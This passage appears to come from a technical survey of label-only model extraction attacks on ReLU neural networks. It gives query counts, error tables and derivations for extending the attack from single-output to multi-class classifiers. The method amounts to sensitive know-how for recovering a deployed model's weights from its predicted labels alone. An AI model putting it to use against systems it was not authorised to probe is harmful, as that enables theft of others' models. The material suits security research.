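| 512-2-1 | 1,029 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.79 million | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| 2048-4-1 | 8,201 | 10⁻¹² | 10.5 million | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.98% |
| 2048-4-1 | 8,201 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 12.0 million | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 25120-4-1 | 100,489 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 107 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |
| 32-2-2-1 | 75 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.19 million | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |
| 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.9 million | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

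To measure the parameter errors, Chen and colleagues put the extracted neurons in the same order as the originals and adjusted for the unavoidable differences in scale. This comparison required the true weights, but the attack itself used only labels.

The network with 10⁵ parameters mentioned in the abstract has only four hidden neurons. Its architecture is 25120-4-1, and 100,480 of its 100,489 parameters are weights from the inputs to those neurons. Extra inputs add relatively little to the attack's difficulty, since the number of queries grows in proportion to them and the formula for computation doesn't include them. The results are therefore limited evidence about networks with more neurons, which are much harder to attack.

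A finer search improved accuracy with few extra queries. For the 2048-4-1 network, refining the search from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ took about 14% more queries and reduced the largest parameter error by a factor of about 160. Label agreement rose only slightly, from 99.98% to 100%. The guaranteed bound on the output error, after allowing for c, fell from 0.07 to less than 0.0001.

Chen and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They divided the ten classes in each dataset into five pairs and trained a separate two-class network for every pair. Each network had two hidden neurons, with the shape 784-2-1 for the MNIST digits and 3072-2-1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

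| Classes | Accuracy of the original | Largest parameter error, ε = 10⁻¹² | Largest parameter error, ε = 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 90.4% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 and 3 | 85.0% | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 and 5 | 85.7% | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 and 7 | 92.9% | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 and 9 | 95.0% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| airplane and automobile | 81.2% | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
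| bird and cat | 68.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| deer and dog | 68.7% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| frog and horse | 84.1% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ship and truck | 80.0% | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the finer precision, extracting each digit network took about 1.3 million queries and each photograph network about 5 million. The errors vary a lot between networks of the same shape attacked with the same precision, by a factor of almost 1,000 among the digit networks. Chen and colleagues suspected that the shape of the decision boundary affects the error, but found no clear rule.

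These experiments show that the attack works on trained weights as well as random ones. They don't test it on a ten-class problem, since every network had one output and one boundary between two classes that the researchers had paired in advance.

### The scalar assumption

Chen and colleagues require the network to have a single output and state in a footnote, "This assumption is fundamental to our work." The attack first relies on this assumption when the attacker finds a boundary point and writes f(x) = 0. If the network has several outputs, only the difference between two logits has to be zero where their classes meet.

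Their list of future work includes "Extend the extraction attack to the case of vector outputs", as well as making the attack more efficient, handling networks in which the required cells don't occur, and attacking other kinds of network. Yi Chen, the first author, has since worked on the last of these. In *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a label-only attack on PReLU networks, whose neurons multiply negative sums by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. They tested it on several hundred networks.

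## Which steps survive when there are more classes

The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues depends on the single output in five places. The attacker sets f(x) to zero on the boundary, treats everything after a neuron as one multiplying factor, uses one sign guess for a whole layer, solves one system of equations for all the biases, and accepts a copy whose output is a constant multiple of the original's. Chen and colleagues did not say which of these steps would fail with several outputs. The test below is original analysis that starts from published equations. It uses the invented 2-2-3 network again:

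f₁ = 2h₁ − h₂, f₂ = h₁ + h₂ − 1, f₃ = 2 − h₁

with h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

### From a zero to a tie

With several outputs, a boundary point is an input at which two logits are equal and no other logit is larger. Chen and colleagues (2026) write the equality for classes i and k as fᵢ(x) − fₖ(x) = 0. Each piece of the boundary therefore belongs to a pair of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, although some pairs may share no boundary.

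A tie between two logits is visible to the attacker only where the other logits are smaller, a requirement with no counterpart in a single-output network. Where a third logit is larger, the two logits still tie, but the label doesn't change, so the attacker can't detect the tie.

The search for boundary points needs almost no change. In the 2-2-3 network, (0, 3) has label 1 and (3, −1) has label 2, but their midpoint (1.5, 1) has label 3. The attacker can still keep halving the segment, as long as one endpoint has label 1 and the other has any different label. The search ends at (1, 5/3), on the boundary between classes 1 and 3, and the attacker can identify these classes from the labels on the two sides.

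The attacker can also still recover the local function, which is now a logit difference. At (1, 5/3), f₁ − f₃ is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 8, and the detours described earlier give x₁ + x₂ − 8/3, which is the same function divided by 3. A detour may enter a third class, but a smaller step avoids this, as in the linear example where Lowd and Meek's method failed.

### A column of factors

With m outputs, the single factor Gⱼ by which the later layers multiply neuron j's output becomes m factors, one for each logit. A boundary point between classes i and k depends only on the difference Gᵢⱼ − Gₖⱼ. In the 2-2-3 network, the factors are the output weights:

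| Neuron | Factors for logits 1, 2 and 3 | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ − f₃ | f₂ − f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2, 1, −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| second | −1, 1, 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Signature recovery still works after this change. The attack divides out the size of the factor, so any non-zero difference gives the same signature. If two classes have the same factor for a neuron, their difference is zero and their shared boundary gives no information about the neuron's weights, but the boundary between another pair of classes may. The individual factors cannot be recovered, because adding 5 to all three numbers in a row of the table would leave every difference unchanged.

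### One sign guess per layer is too few

One guess covers a layer in the single-output attack because all the boundary points chosen for that layer share the constant B in Gⱼsⱼ + B = 0, where sⱼ is the active neuron's positive sum. For classes i and k, the equation becomes

(Gᵢⱼ − Gₖⱼ)sⱼ + (Bᵢ − Bₖ) = 0

Points from one class pair still share a constant as long as the later layers stay in the same state. Points from different pairs generally don't, as two boundary points of the 2-2-3 network show:

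| Boundary point | Active neuron | Classes | Logit difference | Factor | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5/3) | first | 1 and 3 | f₁ − f₃ = 3h₁ − 2 | 3 | −2 |
| (2, −1) | second | 2 and 3 | f₂ − f₃ = h₂ − 3 | 1 | −3 |

One guess works here only because the classes happen to be numbered so that both factors are positive. Suppose that classes 2 and 3 swap numbers and that the attacker always subtracts the higher-numbered logit from the lower-numbered one. The difference at (2, −1) is then 3 − h₂, with a factor of −1, while the factor at (1, 5/3) is still 3. If the attacker guesses that both factors are positive, they recover the second neuron as max(x₂ − x₁, 0), which is active on the wrong side. Guessing that both are negative makes the first neuron wrong instead. This can't happen with a single output, because label 1 always means a positive output.

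The attacker could work out every sign in the layer by guessing the order of the m constants by size, because each factor has the opposite sign to Bᵢ − Bₖ. A single output takes two guesses, while three classes allow 6 orders and ten classes allow 10!, or about 3.6 million.

The attacker would also have to drop one of the checks on candidate networks. The 2024 attack discards a candidate if its output weights don't all have the guessed sign. For classes 1 and 3, the correct output weights are 3 and −1, so an attacker who mixed class pairs and kept this check would discard the correct network.

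### Two output biases in every equation

A single-output network with n hidden neurons has n + 1 biases, and the attack finds them from n + 1 boundary points. A network with m outputs has n + m biases. The equation from each boundary point contains only the difference between two output biases, so adding the same number to all the output biases changes none of the equations. This leaves at most n + m − 1 unknowns that the attacker can find. For the ten-class photograph network with 832 hidden neurons, that is 841 unknowns, but the single-output method would supply only 833 equations.

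The 2-2-3 network is small enough to show the gap. Suppose that the attacker already has the correct weights and needs the hidden biases b₁ and b₂ and the output biases β₁, β₂ and β₃. Three boundary points give

- 3(8/3 + b₁) + (β₁ − β₃) = 0 at (1, 5/3)
- (3 + b₂) + (β₂ − β₃) = 0 at (2, −1)
- 2(5/2 + b₁) + (2 + b₂) + (β₂ − β₃) = 0 at (9/4, 1/4)

The true values are b₂ = 0 and β₂ − β₃ = −3, but b₂ = 1 and β₂ − β₃ = −4 fit just as well. A fourth point settles the matter. At (8/5, 6/5), where classes 1 and 3 meet and both neurons are active, the equation is

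3(14/5 + b₁) − (2/5 + b₂) + (β₁ − β₃) = 0

The only solution is now b₁ = −2, b₂ = 0, β₁ − β₃ = −2 and β₂ − β₃ = −3. A linear system still gives the biases, but it needs m − 2 more equations than before, and the class pairs in it must link all the classes. If no chosen point involves class 7, for example, β₇ does not appear in the system.

### A correct copy with different logits

For a single output, the copy f̂ has to equal c × f for one positive constant c. Ito and colleagues (2026) point out that labels constrain the copy less when there are several logits, because an attacker can't detect whether all the logits have been multiplied by the same positive factor or had the same affine function added to them.

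The added function doesn't have to be affine. Adding h₁ to every logit of the 2-2-3 network gives

f̂₁ = 3h₁ − h₂, f̂₂ = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1, f̂₃ = 2

This network has the same shape and hidden neurons, and it returns the same label at every input. At (3, 1), however, the logits change from 2, 3 and 0 to 4, 5 and 2. Multiplying 0 by a constant cannot give 2, so this copy would fail the old criterion even though it never gives a wrong label. Ito and colleagues instead measure success by label agreement.

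### Two outputs

A network with two outputs reduces exactly to one with a single output. The predicted label depends only on the sign of f₁ − f₂, and the attacker can obtain this difference by subtracting the second output's weight row and bias from the first's, which leaves the hidden layers unchanged.

If the attacker uses f₂ − f₁ and reads label 0 as class 1, the two networks agree at every input, including ties, under Chen and colleagues' tie-breaking rules.

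For example, if a network keeps only the second and third logits of the 2-2-3 network, their difference is f₂ − f₃ = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3. This is the single-output network used as the worked example for the 2024 attack, so the same steps recover it. The attack's restriction to scalar outputs therefore matters only when there are three or more classes.

### One class against the rest

An attacker facing three or more classes could merge all the labels except one and treat each answer as "class 3" or "not class 3". This has an obvious attraction: every answer is usable, and no third label can get in the way. The function whose sign gives the merged label is f₃ − max(f₁, f₂), and the maximum causes the trouble. The boundary of class 3 has four straight pieces:

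| Active neurons | Neighbouring class | Line |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 8/3 |
| both | 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 |
| both | 2 | 3x₁ + x₂ = 7 |
| second only | 2 | x₁ − x₂ = 3 |

A single-output network with two hidden neurons has at most three cells in which its output varies, so its boundary can follow at most three different lines. The boundary of class 3 follows four, so no 2-2-1 network can have it. Two of these four lines lie in the same ReLU cell and meet at (2, 1), where all three logits equal 1. At that point the class on the other side of the boundary changes, but neither hidden neuron switches.

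Extra hidden layers can compute the maximum. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, starts from two identities:

max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t) and t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

One extra layer of three neurons is enough for three classes, but with ten classes the extra layers have to find the largest of nine logits. Myrisiotis cites a proof by Rueß and colleagues that two hidden layers are necessary and sufficient to compute the maximum of between 3 and 12 numbers.

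The known constructions get deeper as the number of classes grows. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) proves that ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers, so eight are enough for the 999 other logits of a 1,000-class network. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, say it is completely open whether some fixed number of hidden layers, possibly two, is always enough.

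Separating one class from the rest can thus be written as a single-output network that is deeper than the original. The 2024 attack doesn't directly apply to this network because, to recover a layer's weights, it needs a boundary point where every neuron in the previous layer is active. In the three-class construction, the added layer contains both ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), which can never be active together.

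### One class pair at a time

If the attacker instead fixes two classes i and k, the target becomes fᵢ − fₖ. This is a single-output network with the original's hidden layers and the difference of two output rows as its output weights. There is one factor per neuron again, one shared constant and one output bias, βᵢ − βₖ. The criterion f̂ = c × f also makes sense again, with fᵢ − fₖ in place of f. The procedure needs three small changes:

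- Keep a boundary point only if the labels on its two sides are i and k.
- Repeat a search with a smaller step if a third label appears.
- Compare the candidate networks with the original only on inputs that have label i or k.

Discarding boundary points from the other pairs of classes adds relatively few queries when the input has many dimensions. At a precision of 10⁻¹⁴, finding a boundary point takes about 47 queries, while recovering the local function there takes about 36,000 for a digit image with 784 pixels. If the boundary points were spread evenly over 45 pairs, the attacker would discard 44 for every one kept, which would add about 2,000 queries per useful point, or about 6%.

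The real difficulty is that the attack needs boundary points in particular cells, and all of them have to lie on the visible boundary of the chosen pair. For the 2-2-3 network, these are the cells with only the first neuron active, only the second active, and both active:

| Classes | Logit difference | First neuron only | Second neuron only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | h₁ − 2h₂ + 1 | no tie | class 3 covers the tie | visible |
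| 1 and 3 | 3h₁ − h₂ − 2 | visible | no tie | visible |
| 2 and 3 | 2h₁ + h₂ − 3 | class 1 covers the tie | visible | visible |

No pair has all three. Classes 2 and 3 come closest, and the difference between their logits is the function that the attack recovered when it was the only output. That recovery used the boundary point (1, 2.5). In the three-class network, the second and third logits still tie there at 1/2, but the first logit is 3, so the label is 1 all around the point and the same attack can no longer recover the function. Combining the pairs 1–3 and 2–3 would supply all the necessary cells, but the attacker would need the extra sign guesses and the larger system for the biases.

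Ten classes would probably hide far more ties. If a single neuron is active, and its ten factors and the ten constants are independent draws from the same normal distribution, then on average 22.5 of the 45 pairs of classes tie at some positive value of the neuron's sum, but only about 1.4 of these ties are visible. The figure of 1.4 comes from the expected number of corners of the convex hull of ten random points in the plane. This estimate ignores whether any input reaches the required cell, and trained weights won't follow this distribution exactly. The attack would succeed only if the same pair's tie were visible for every neuron.

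Some cells may be missing for reasons unrelated to the classes. Ito and colleagues (2025) report that trained networks can contain neurons that stay active across many queries. If a layer has a neuron that is always active, no other neuron in that layer can be the only active one. Choosing a different class pair doesn't help, because all pairs share the same hidden layers.

Fixing a class pair thus removes the conceptual obstacle that Chen and colleagues called fundamental, but it makes suitable boundary points rarer. The amount of computation also remains exponential, because the number of hidden neurons does not change. Extracting even a 784-10-10 digit classifier, which has one hidden layer of ten neurons, would take about 2¹¹⁴ steps by the 2024 formula.

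## What the labels of several classes determine

Restricting the attack to one class pair leaves too few visible boundary points, so an attacker who faces ten classes has to combine the boundaries of several pairs. What they can learn that way has a limit that no number of queries can overcome. The limit is easiest to find for the output layer, so suppose that the attacker has already recovered the hidden layers, up to the order and positive scale of the neurons. Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer, a vector of d numbers. Class i then has the logit

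fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the class's row of d output weights and bᵢ is its bias. Derivations below that name no source are original.

### Changes that leave every label alone

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, write down the changes to an output layer that no label can reveal. Multiply every row and every bias by the same positive number λ, then add the same vector v to every row and the same number β to every bias:

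wᵢ → λwᵢ + v and bᵢ → λbᵢ + β

Each logit fᵢ(x) becomes λfᵢ(x) + v·h(x) + β. The added term v·h(x) + β is the same for all classes, so the largest logit stays the largest. The copy of the 2-2-3 network with h₁ added to every logit is the case λ = 1, v = (1, 0) and β = 0.

Many changes that an output layer cannot produce also leave the labels the same. For example, adding x₁ to every logit of the 2-2-3 network changes no label. No choice of output weights can do this, because h₁ and h₂ are both zero at (0, 1) and at (−5, 1), which forces these two inputs to have the same logits. Applying the exponential function to every logit also preserves the labels, but the results are no longer affine in h(x). An attacker who keeps the hidden layers fixed normally needs to consider only λ, v and β.

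These changes give a count of what the attacker can hope to recover. With m classes, the output layer has m(d + 1) parameters. The common shift (v and β) removes d + 1 of them, and the scale λ removes one more, which leaves

(m − 1)(d + 1) − 1

| Output layer | Parameters | Lost to the common shift | Lost to the scale | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-3 network | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| two classes, d = 16 | 34 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
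| ten classes, d = 16 | 170 | 17 | 1 | 152 |
| ten classes, d = 64 | 650 | 65 | 1 | 584 |

The last row describes the network that Carlini and colleagues attacked, which sorts photographs into ten classes. A single-output network with d = 16 has 17 output parameters, but the labels don't determine their overall scale, so only 16 numbers can be recovered, as many as for a network with two classes.

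The count for a whole network can be checked against its boundary. The 2-2-3 network has 15 parameters. Scaling its two hidden neurons removes two, the common shift removes three and the overall scale removes one, which leaves nine. Its visible boundary has five straight pieces: two between classes 1 and 3, two between classes 2 and 3, and one between classes 1 and 2. Each line takes two numbers to describe, which makes ten. Three of the lines must meet at the three-way tie at (2, 1), which removes one and leaves nine adjustable numbers, matching the parameter count.

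The common shift usually contains little that the network learned in training. Classifiers normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the correct class gets a high softmax probability. One training example changes the row of class i in proportion to (pᵢ − yᵢ)h(x), where pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ add up to one, so the changes to all the rows add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the rows therefore keeps its random starting value. Other training methods, such as Adam or weight decay, move this average, but moving it never changes a prediction.

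### Two tests for a copy

For several classes, the single-output criterion f̂ = c × f naturally becomes a condition on logit differences:

f̂ᵢ(x) − f̂ₖ(x) = c × (fᵢ(x) − fₖ(x)) for every input x and all classes i and k

The constant c must be the same for every pair. The copy with h₁ added to every logit failed the old criterion but passes this one with c = 1, because the additions cancel in every difference. To run the test, a researcher can take each network's logits at an input, subtract their average, and check whether multiplying one resulting vector by a single constant gives the other.

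Real copies contain small errors, so for networks with one output, Chen and colleagues allow an error of up to ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. The same allowance works for several outputs if it applies to every logit difference at once. An error of at most ε in each difference can change the label only where the largest logit's lead over the next one, multiplied by c, is at most ε. Biswas and colleagues prove a similar bound for individual logits. If none is off by more than V, the label stays the same wherever the largest logit leads by more than 2V. A copy that nearly passes the test on differences can therefore disagree with the original only in a band around the decision boundary.

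Label agreement is the weaker test, and Ito and colleagues define it relative to a probability distribution over inputs. An attacker can measure it with ordinary queries, but the test on differences needs the original's logits, so only someone with access to the network can run it. If two networks agree on all of 100,000 random inputs, their true rate of disagreement is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the distribution the inputs were drawn from. The copy could be entirely wrong about a class if inputs from that distribution almost never fall in the class's region.

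### Three boundaries and their factors

An attacker who traces the boundary between two classes learns its position and direction, but not how steeply the logit difference changes across it. In the 2026 paper *Normal Alignment*, the attacker obtains only the unit normal g/‖g‖ of a piece of boundary, where g is the gradient of the logit difference. The attacker therefore knows g only up to an unknown positive factor, with a separate factor for each class pair.

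A linear model with two inputs shows the effect:

f₁ = 2x₁, f₂ = x₂, f₃ = 0

At (1, 2), where classes 1 and 2 meet, the detours described earlier give only the ratio of the two coefficients, 2 to −1. The labels on the two sides determine the overall sign. The scale remains unknown, because multiplying all the logits by ten would change neither the boundary nor the lengths of the detours.

| Classes | Visible boundary | True difference | Difference known from labels |
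|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | x₁ = 0, with x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ | s × x₁ |
| 2 and 3 | x₂ = 0, with x₁ ≤ 0 | x₂ | t × x₂ |
| 1 and 2 | x₂ = 2x₁, with x₁ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ − x₂ | r × (2x₁ − x₂) |

The factors s, t and r are unknown positive numbers. Suppose the attacker uses only the boundaries with class 3 and sets both s and t to 1. The copy then has the logits x₁, x₂ and 0. It reproduces both boundaries with class 3 exactly, but it puts the boundary between classes 1 and 2 on x₂ = x₁ instead of x₂ = 2x₁. In the wedge between these two lines, the original returns label 1 and the copy returns label 2. At (2, 3), for instance, the original's first two logits are 4 and 3, and the copy's are 2 and 3.

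The wedge runs from 45 to 63.4 degrees, so it covers 18.4 of 360 degrees, or 5.1% of the plane. On inputs spread evenly in all directions, the copy's label agreement would be 94.9%, even though the attacker measured both boundaries they used without error. With a worse ratio, where s is far too small compared with t, the wedge's width would approach 63.4 degrees, or 17.6% of the plane.

The boundary between classes 1 and 2 supplies the missing ratio. The difference f₁ − f₂ equals (f₁ − f₃) − (f₂ − f₃), so

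s × x₁ − t × x₂ = r × (2x₁ − x₂)

for all x₁ and x₂. It follows that s = 2r and t = r. Only r remains unknown, and it is the overall scale that no label can reveal.

A single point on the third boundary is enough to link the factors s and t here. At (1, 2), the condition s × 1 = t × 2 gives s = 2t. The three-way tie at (0, 0) does not help, because all three logits are equal there for any s and t. An attacker therefore has to follow the third boundary away from the tie.

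### Solving for the output layer

The method for recovering hidden neurons relies on finding bends where a ReLU switches, so it doesn't work on the output layer, which has no ReLUs. The Eurocrypt 2025 attack therefore recovers every layer except the output layer. In *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) introduced a technique that recovers the output layer from labels in polynomial time and with a polynomial number of queries. They applied their methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10.

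The example with three factors also leads to a general method, derived here independently of theirs. Every boundary point x between classes i and k gives one linear equation:

(wᵢ − wₖ)·h(x) + (bᵢ − bₖ) = 0

The attacker knows the hidden layers and can compute h(x), so the only unknowns are the output weights and biases. The equations mix all class pairs, and solving them together takes care of the factors. The attacker proceeds as follows:

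1. Collect boundary points from several class pairs and note the two labels at each.
2. Set the row and bias of one class to zero, which uses up the freedom of the common shift.
3. Solve the equations. With enough of them, the solutions are all multiples of a single vector.
4. Choose any length for that vector, which uses up the freedom of scale.
5. Compare the result with the label of one input away from the boundary. If it predicts the wrong class, reverse all the signs.

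For the 2-2-3 network, let class 3 be the one with zero row and bias. Write p₁, p₂ and p₀ for the weights and bias of class 1, and q₁, q₂ and q₀ for those of class 2. Five boundary points are enough:

| Boundary point | Classes | h₁ and h₂ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5/3) | 1 and 3 | 2/3 and 0 | (2/3)p₁ + p₀ = 0 |
| (8/5, 6/5) | 1 and 3 | 4/5 and 2/5 | (4/5)p₁ + (2/5)p₂ + p₀ = 0 |
| (2, −1) | 2 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 3q₂ + q₀ = 0 |
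| (9/4, 1/4) | 2 and 3 | 1/2 and 2 | (1/2)q₁ + 2q₂ + q₀ = 0 |
| (7/2, 3/2) | 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3(p₁ − q₁) + 2(p₂ − q₂) + (p₀ − q₀) = 0 |

The two points between classes 1 and 3 give (p₁, p₂, p₀) = s × (3, −1, −2). The two points between classes 2 and 3 give (q₁, q₂, q₀) = t × (2, 1, −3). Putting both into the last equation gives 5s − 5t = 0, so s = t.

The sign of s is still open. At (3, 1), where both hidden neurons have value 2, the three logits are 2s, 3s and 0. The original returns label 2 there, so s must be positive, since a negative s would make class 3 the winner. With s = 1, the copy is

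f̂₁ = 3h₁ − h₂ − 2, f̂₂ = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3, f̂₃ = 0

The copy's logits are the original logits with f₃ subtracted from each. The copy passes the test on differences with c = 1 and gives every input the same label as the original.

### How many boundaries are enough

For ten classes and d = 16, setting one class to zero leaves nine rows of 17 numbers, or 153 unknowns. The overall scale stays free, so the attacker needs 152 independent equations. One pair of classes gives at most 16, however many boundary points the attacker collects, because its equations involve only the 17 numbers in wᵢ − wₖ and bᵢ − bₖ, and the true difference solves them all.

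Nine pairs can link the ten classes in a tree, with exactly one route between any two classes. For example, one class may meet each of the other nine, or the classes may form a chain. Such a tree gives 9 × 16 = 144 equations, which determine the directions of nine differences but leave a separate unknown factor for each. One factor is the overall scale, so eight ratios are missing. They have to come from pairs that close a loop, as the boundary between classes 1 and 2 did in the linear model.

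| Class pairs used | Independent equations | Factors still free |
|---|---|---|
| nine pairs in a tree | 144 | 9 |
| the tree and one pair that closes a triangle | 145 | 8 |
| the tree and eight pairs that link all the factors through triangles | 152 | 1 |
| a chain of nine pairs and the pair that joins its ends | 152 | 1 |
| all 45 pairs | 152 | 1 |

In general, a loop through L classes provides up to L − 2 of the missing ratios. A triangle provides one, and a ring through all ten classes provides eight. These counts assume that the differences along the loop are linearly independent, which would be true for random weights. All 45 pairs would give 45 × 16 = 720 equations, of which 568 follow from the others. The attacker can still use these extra equations to average out measurement errors and detect a boundary point with the wrong class pair.

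The tree exists if each of the ten classes is the predicted label for some input, because input space is connected and the classes therefore cannot be split into two groups with no boundary between them. The loops are not guaranteed to exist.

A pair can also supply fewer than 16 equations. A neuron that is inactive at a boundary point outputs zero there, so its output weights drop out of the equation. If eight of the 16 neurons are active in a ReLU cell, the boundary points in that cell give at most eight independent equations for the pair, and the attacker has to combine several cells in which different neurons are active. If a neuron is inactive along the whole visible boundary between two classes, that boundary gives no information about the difference in its output weights, but other pairs may. For example, if the neuron is inactive wherever classes 4 and 7 meet, the difference can be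 found from the boundaries that each class shares with class 2.

The output layer adds relatively few queries to an attack. Finding 152 well-chosen boundary points takes about 7,100 queries, at about 47 each. An attacker can often avoid these queries, because every dual point collected for the hidden layers is also a boundary point. Ito and colleagues extracted ten-class networks in 2026 and recovered the output layer without additional queries. They list its ten units among the recovered neurons, but labels can determine the rows of those units only up to the common shift and scale.

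Biswas and colleagues use a statistical fit instead of boundary equations. They compute h(x) for many labelled inputs and train a multi-class logistic regression to predict the labels. An ordinary label at x implies only that one logit is at least as large as the others, so it gives inequalities, whereas a boundary point gives an equation. The fit is therefore less exact than the boundary equations when the hidden layers are correct, but it has an advantage when they are wrong, as in Biswas and colleagues' experiments. Errors in h(x) make the boundary equations inconsistent, while a fit can still find weights that predict most labels.

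The free scale also affects this fit. If the recovered hidden layers are exact, some output layer predicts every label correctly, and multiplying it by a larger λ makes every prediction more confident. The loss keeps falling as λ grows and never reaches a minimum. Biswas and colleagues note that a finite fit needs a stopping rule or a penalty on large weights, especially when the data are separable in this way. They use a weak penalty and at most 2,000 iterations, so the size of the resulting weights depends on these choices and not on the original network.

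### A class that never wins

The formula for recoverable parameters assumes that every class is the predicted label for some input, but a network can have a class that is never predicted. For example, if the 2-2-3 network had a fourth class whose logit was always 1/2, that class would never be predicted, because at least one of the other logits is always 1 or more. If h₁ is at most 1, then f₃ = 2 − h₁ is at least 1. If h₁ is greater than 1, then f₁ + f₂ = 3h₁ − 1 is greater than 2, so f₁ or f₂ is greater than 1.

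Because the fourth class never wins, labels cannot distinguish its logit from −1,000 or h₁/2. Each query shows only that the fourth logit is no larger than the winner's at that input. This rules out some weight rows for the class, but no number of queries can determine the row exactly. A class that never wins therefore removes its whole row and bias from the count. With ten classes, d = 16 and one such class, the number of recoverable parameters falls from 152 to 135.

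The same picture has a name in geometry. In the space of the last hidden layer, the regions where each class wins form a power diagram. Each class has a centre wᵢ/2, and h belongs to the class for which

‖h − wᵢ/2‖² − (bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²/4)

is smallest. Expanding the square gives ‖h‖² − wᵢ·h − bᵢ, and ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the smallest value belongs to the largest logit. If all the bracketed terms are equal, each point belongs to the nearest centre. If they differ, a centre can end up with no region at all.

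An attacker can copy the labels correctly without knowing the invisible class, but has to keep it from winning in the copy. Biswas and colleagues warn against filling its row and bias with zeros, because a class with a zero row can still have the largest logit. A common shift of the other logits leaves the labels of the visible classes unchanged, but can move all those logits below zero. In the 2-2-3 network, a fourth logit of zero never wins. Subtracting 2 from the three original logits gives an equally correct copy of the three-class network, but at (2, 1) all three become −1, and a fourth logit of zero wins. The simplest remedy is to leave the invisible class out of the comparison.

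No finite number of queries can prove that the network never predicts a given class, since the region where it does may be very small or far from the inputs the attacker tries. If such a region exists, a copy that omits the class mislabels every input in it. This error would barely lower label agreement on random inputs.

### Classes that never meet

Some pairs of classes may not share a boundary, because the last hidden layer's output h cannot take every value in its 16 dimensions. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the earlier layers restrict them further, so two classes may tie for the largest logit only at values of h that no input produces. If h could take any value, and the nine differences between the output rows were linearly independent, all 45 pairs would share a boundary, because some h would give any set of nine logit differences.

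A missing pair does no harm if other pairs still link all the factors. The worst case is a tree without loops, as in this linear model:

f₁ = −x₁ − 1, f₂ = 0, f₃ = x₁ − 1

Class 1 wins when x₁ is below −1, class 3 wins when it is above 1, and class 2 wins in between, so the regions of classes 1 and 3 never touch. The attacker can replace f₃ with 5x₁ − 5 without changing any label. This multiplies f₃ − f₂ by 5 but leaves f₁ − f₂ unchanged, so the copy fails the test on differences even though its label agreement is perfect on every distribution. Logits 1 and 3 now tie at x₁ = 2/3 instead of 0, but the labels don't reveal this because class 2 wins at both values.

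The test on differences thus requires more than the labels determine when the visible boundaries form no loops. With d = 16 and ten classes whose boundaries form a tree, it requires 152 numbers, but the boundary equations can give only 144. In this three-class example, an attacker who cares only about labels can choose the remaining factors freely. But in a network with many cells, a bad choice could make a hidden tie visible, so the attacker would still need to check the copy with further queries.

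### Neurons that labels do not show

So far the hidden layers were given, but the common shift can also hide a neuron. Adding a third hidden neuron, h₃ = max(x₁ − 3, 0), to the 2-2-3 network, with outgoing weight 5 to all three logits, gives each logit a kink at x₁ = 3, where its slope along x₁ rises by 5. An attacker who sees the logits can find this kink and recover the neuron's weights, but one who sees only labels cannot, because the neuron never changes which logit is largest.

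A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit changes neither the predicted label nor the softmax probabilities, because both depend only on the differences between logits. A copy can therefore omit the neuron and return the same probabilities for every input. For most other neurons, full probabilities reveal much more than labels do.

This is the extreme case of the equal factors described earlier. Biswas and colleagues show that the gradient of a logit difference changes at a neuron's critical hyperplane in proportion to the difference between the two classes' factors for that neuron. Here that difference is zero for every pair of classes, so no decision boundary bends at the hyperplane.

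Exactly equal factors are unlikely in a trained network, but nearly equal ones also cause trouble. Suppose h₃ had outgoing weights of 5.1, 5 and 5. An attacker with access to the logits would find the neuron easily, because they would measure jumps of about 5. A label-only attacker would have only the boundaries between classes, where the large common part of the weights cancels. The boundary of class 1 with each of the other two would bend only by an amount that corresponds to 0.1, and the boundary between classes 2 and 3 would not bend at all.

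For a neuron in an earlier layer, the factors depend on which later neurons are active. They can be equal for all classes in one cell and different in another, so the attacker may find the neuron by following the boundary in the second cell. In the last hidden layer, the factors are the output weights, which are the same in every cell.

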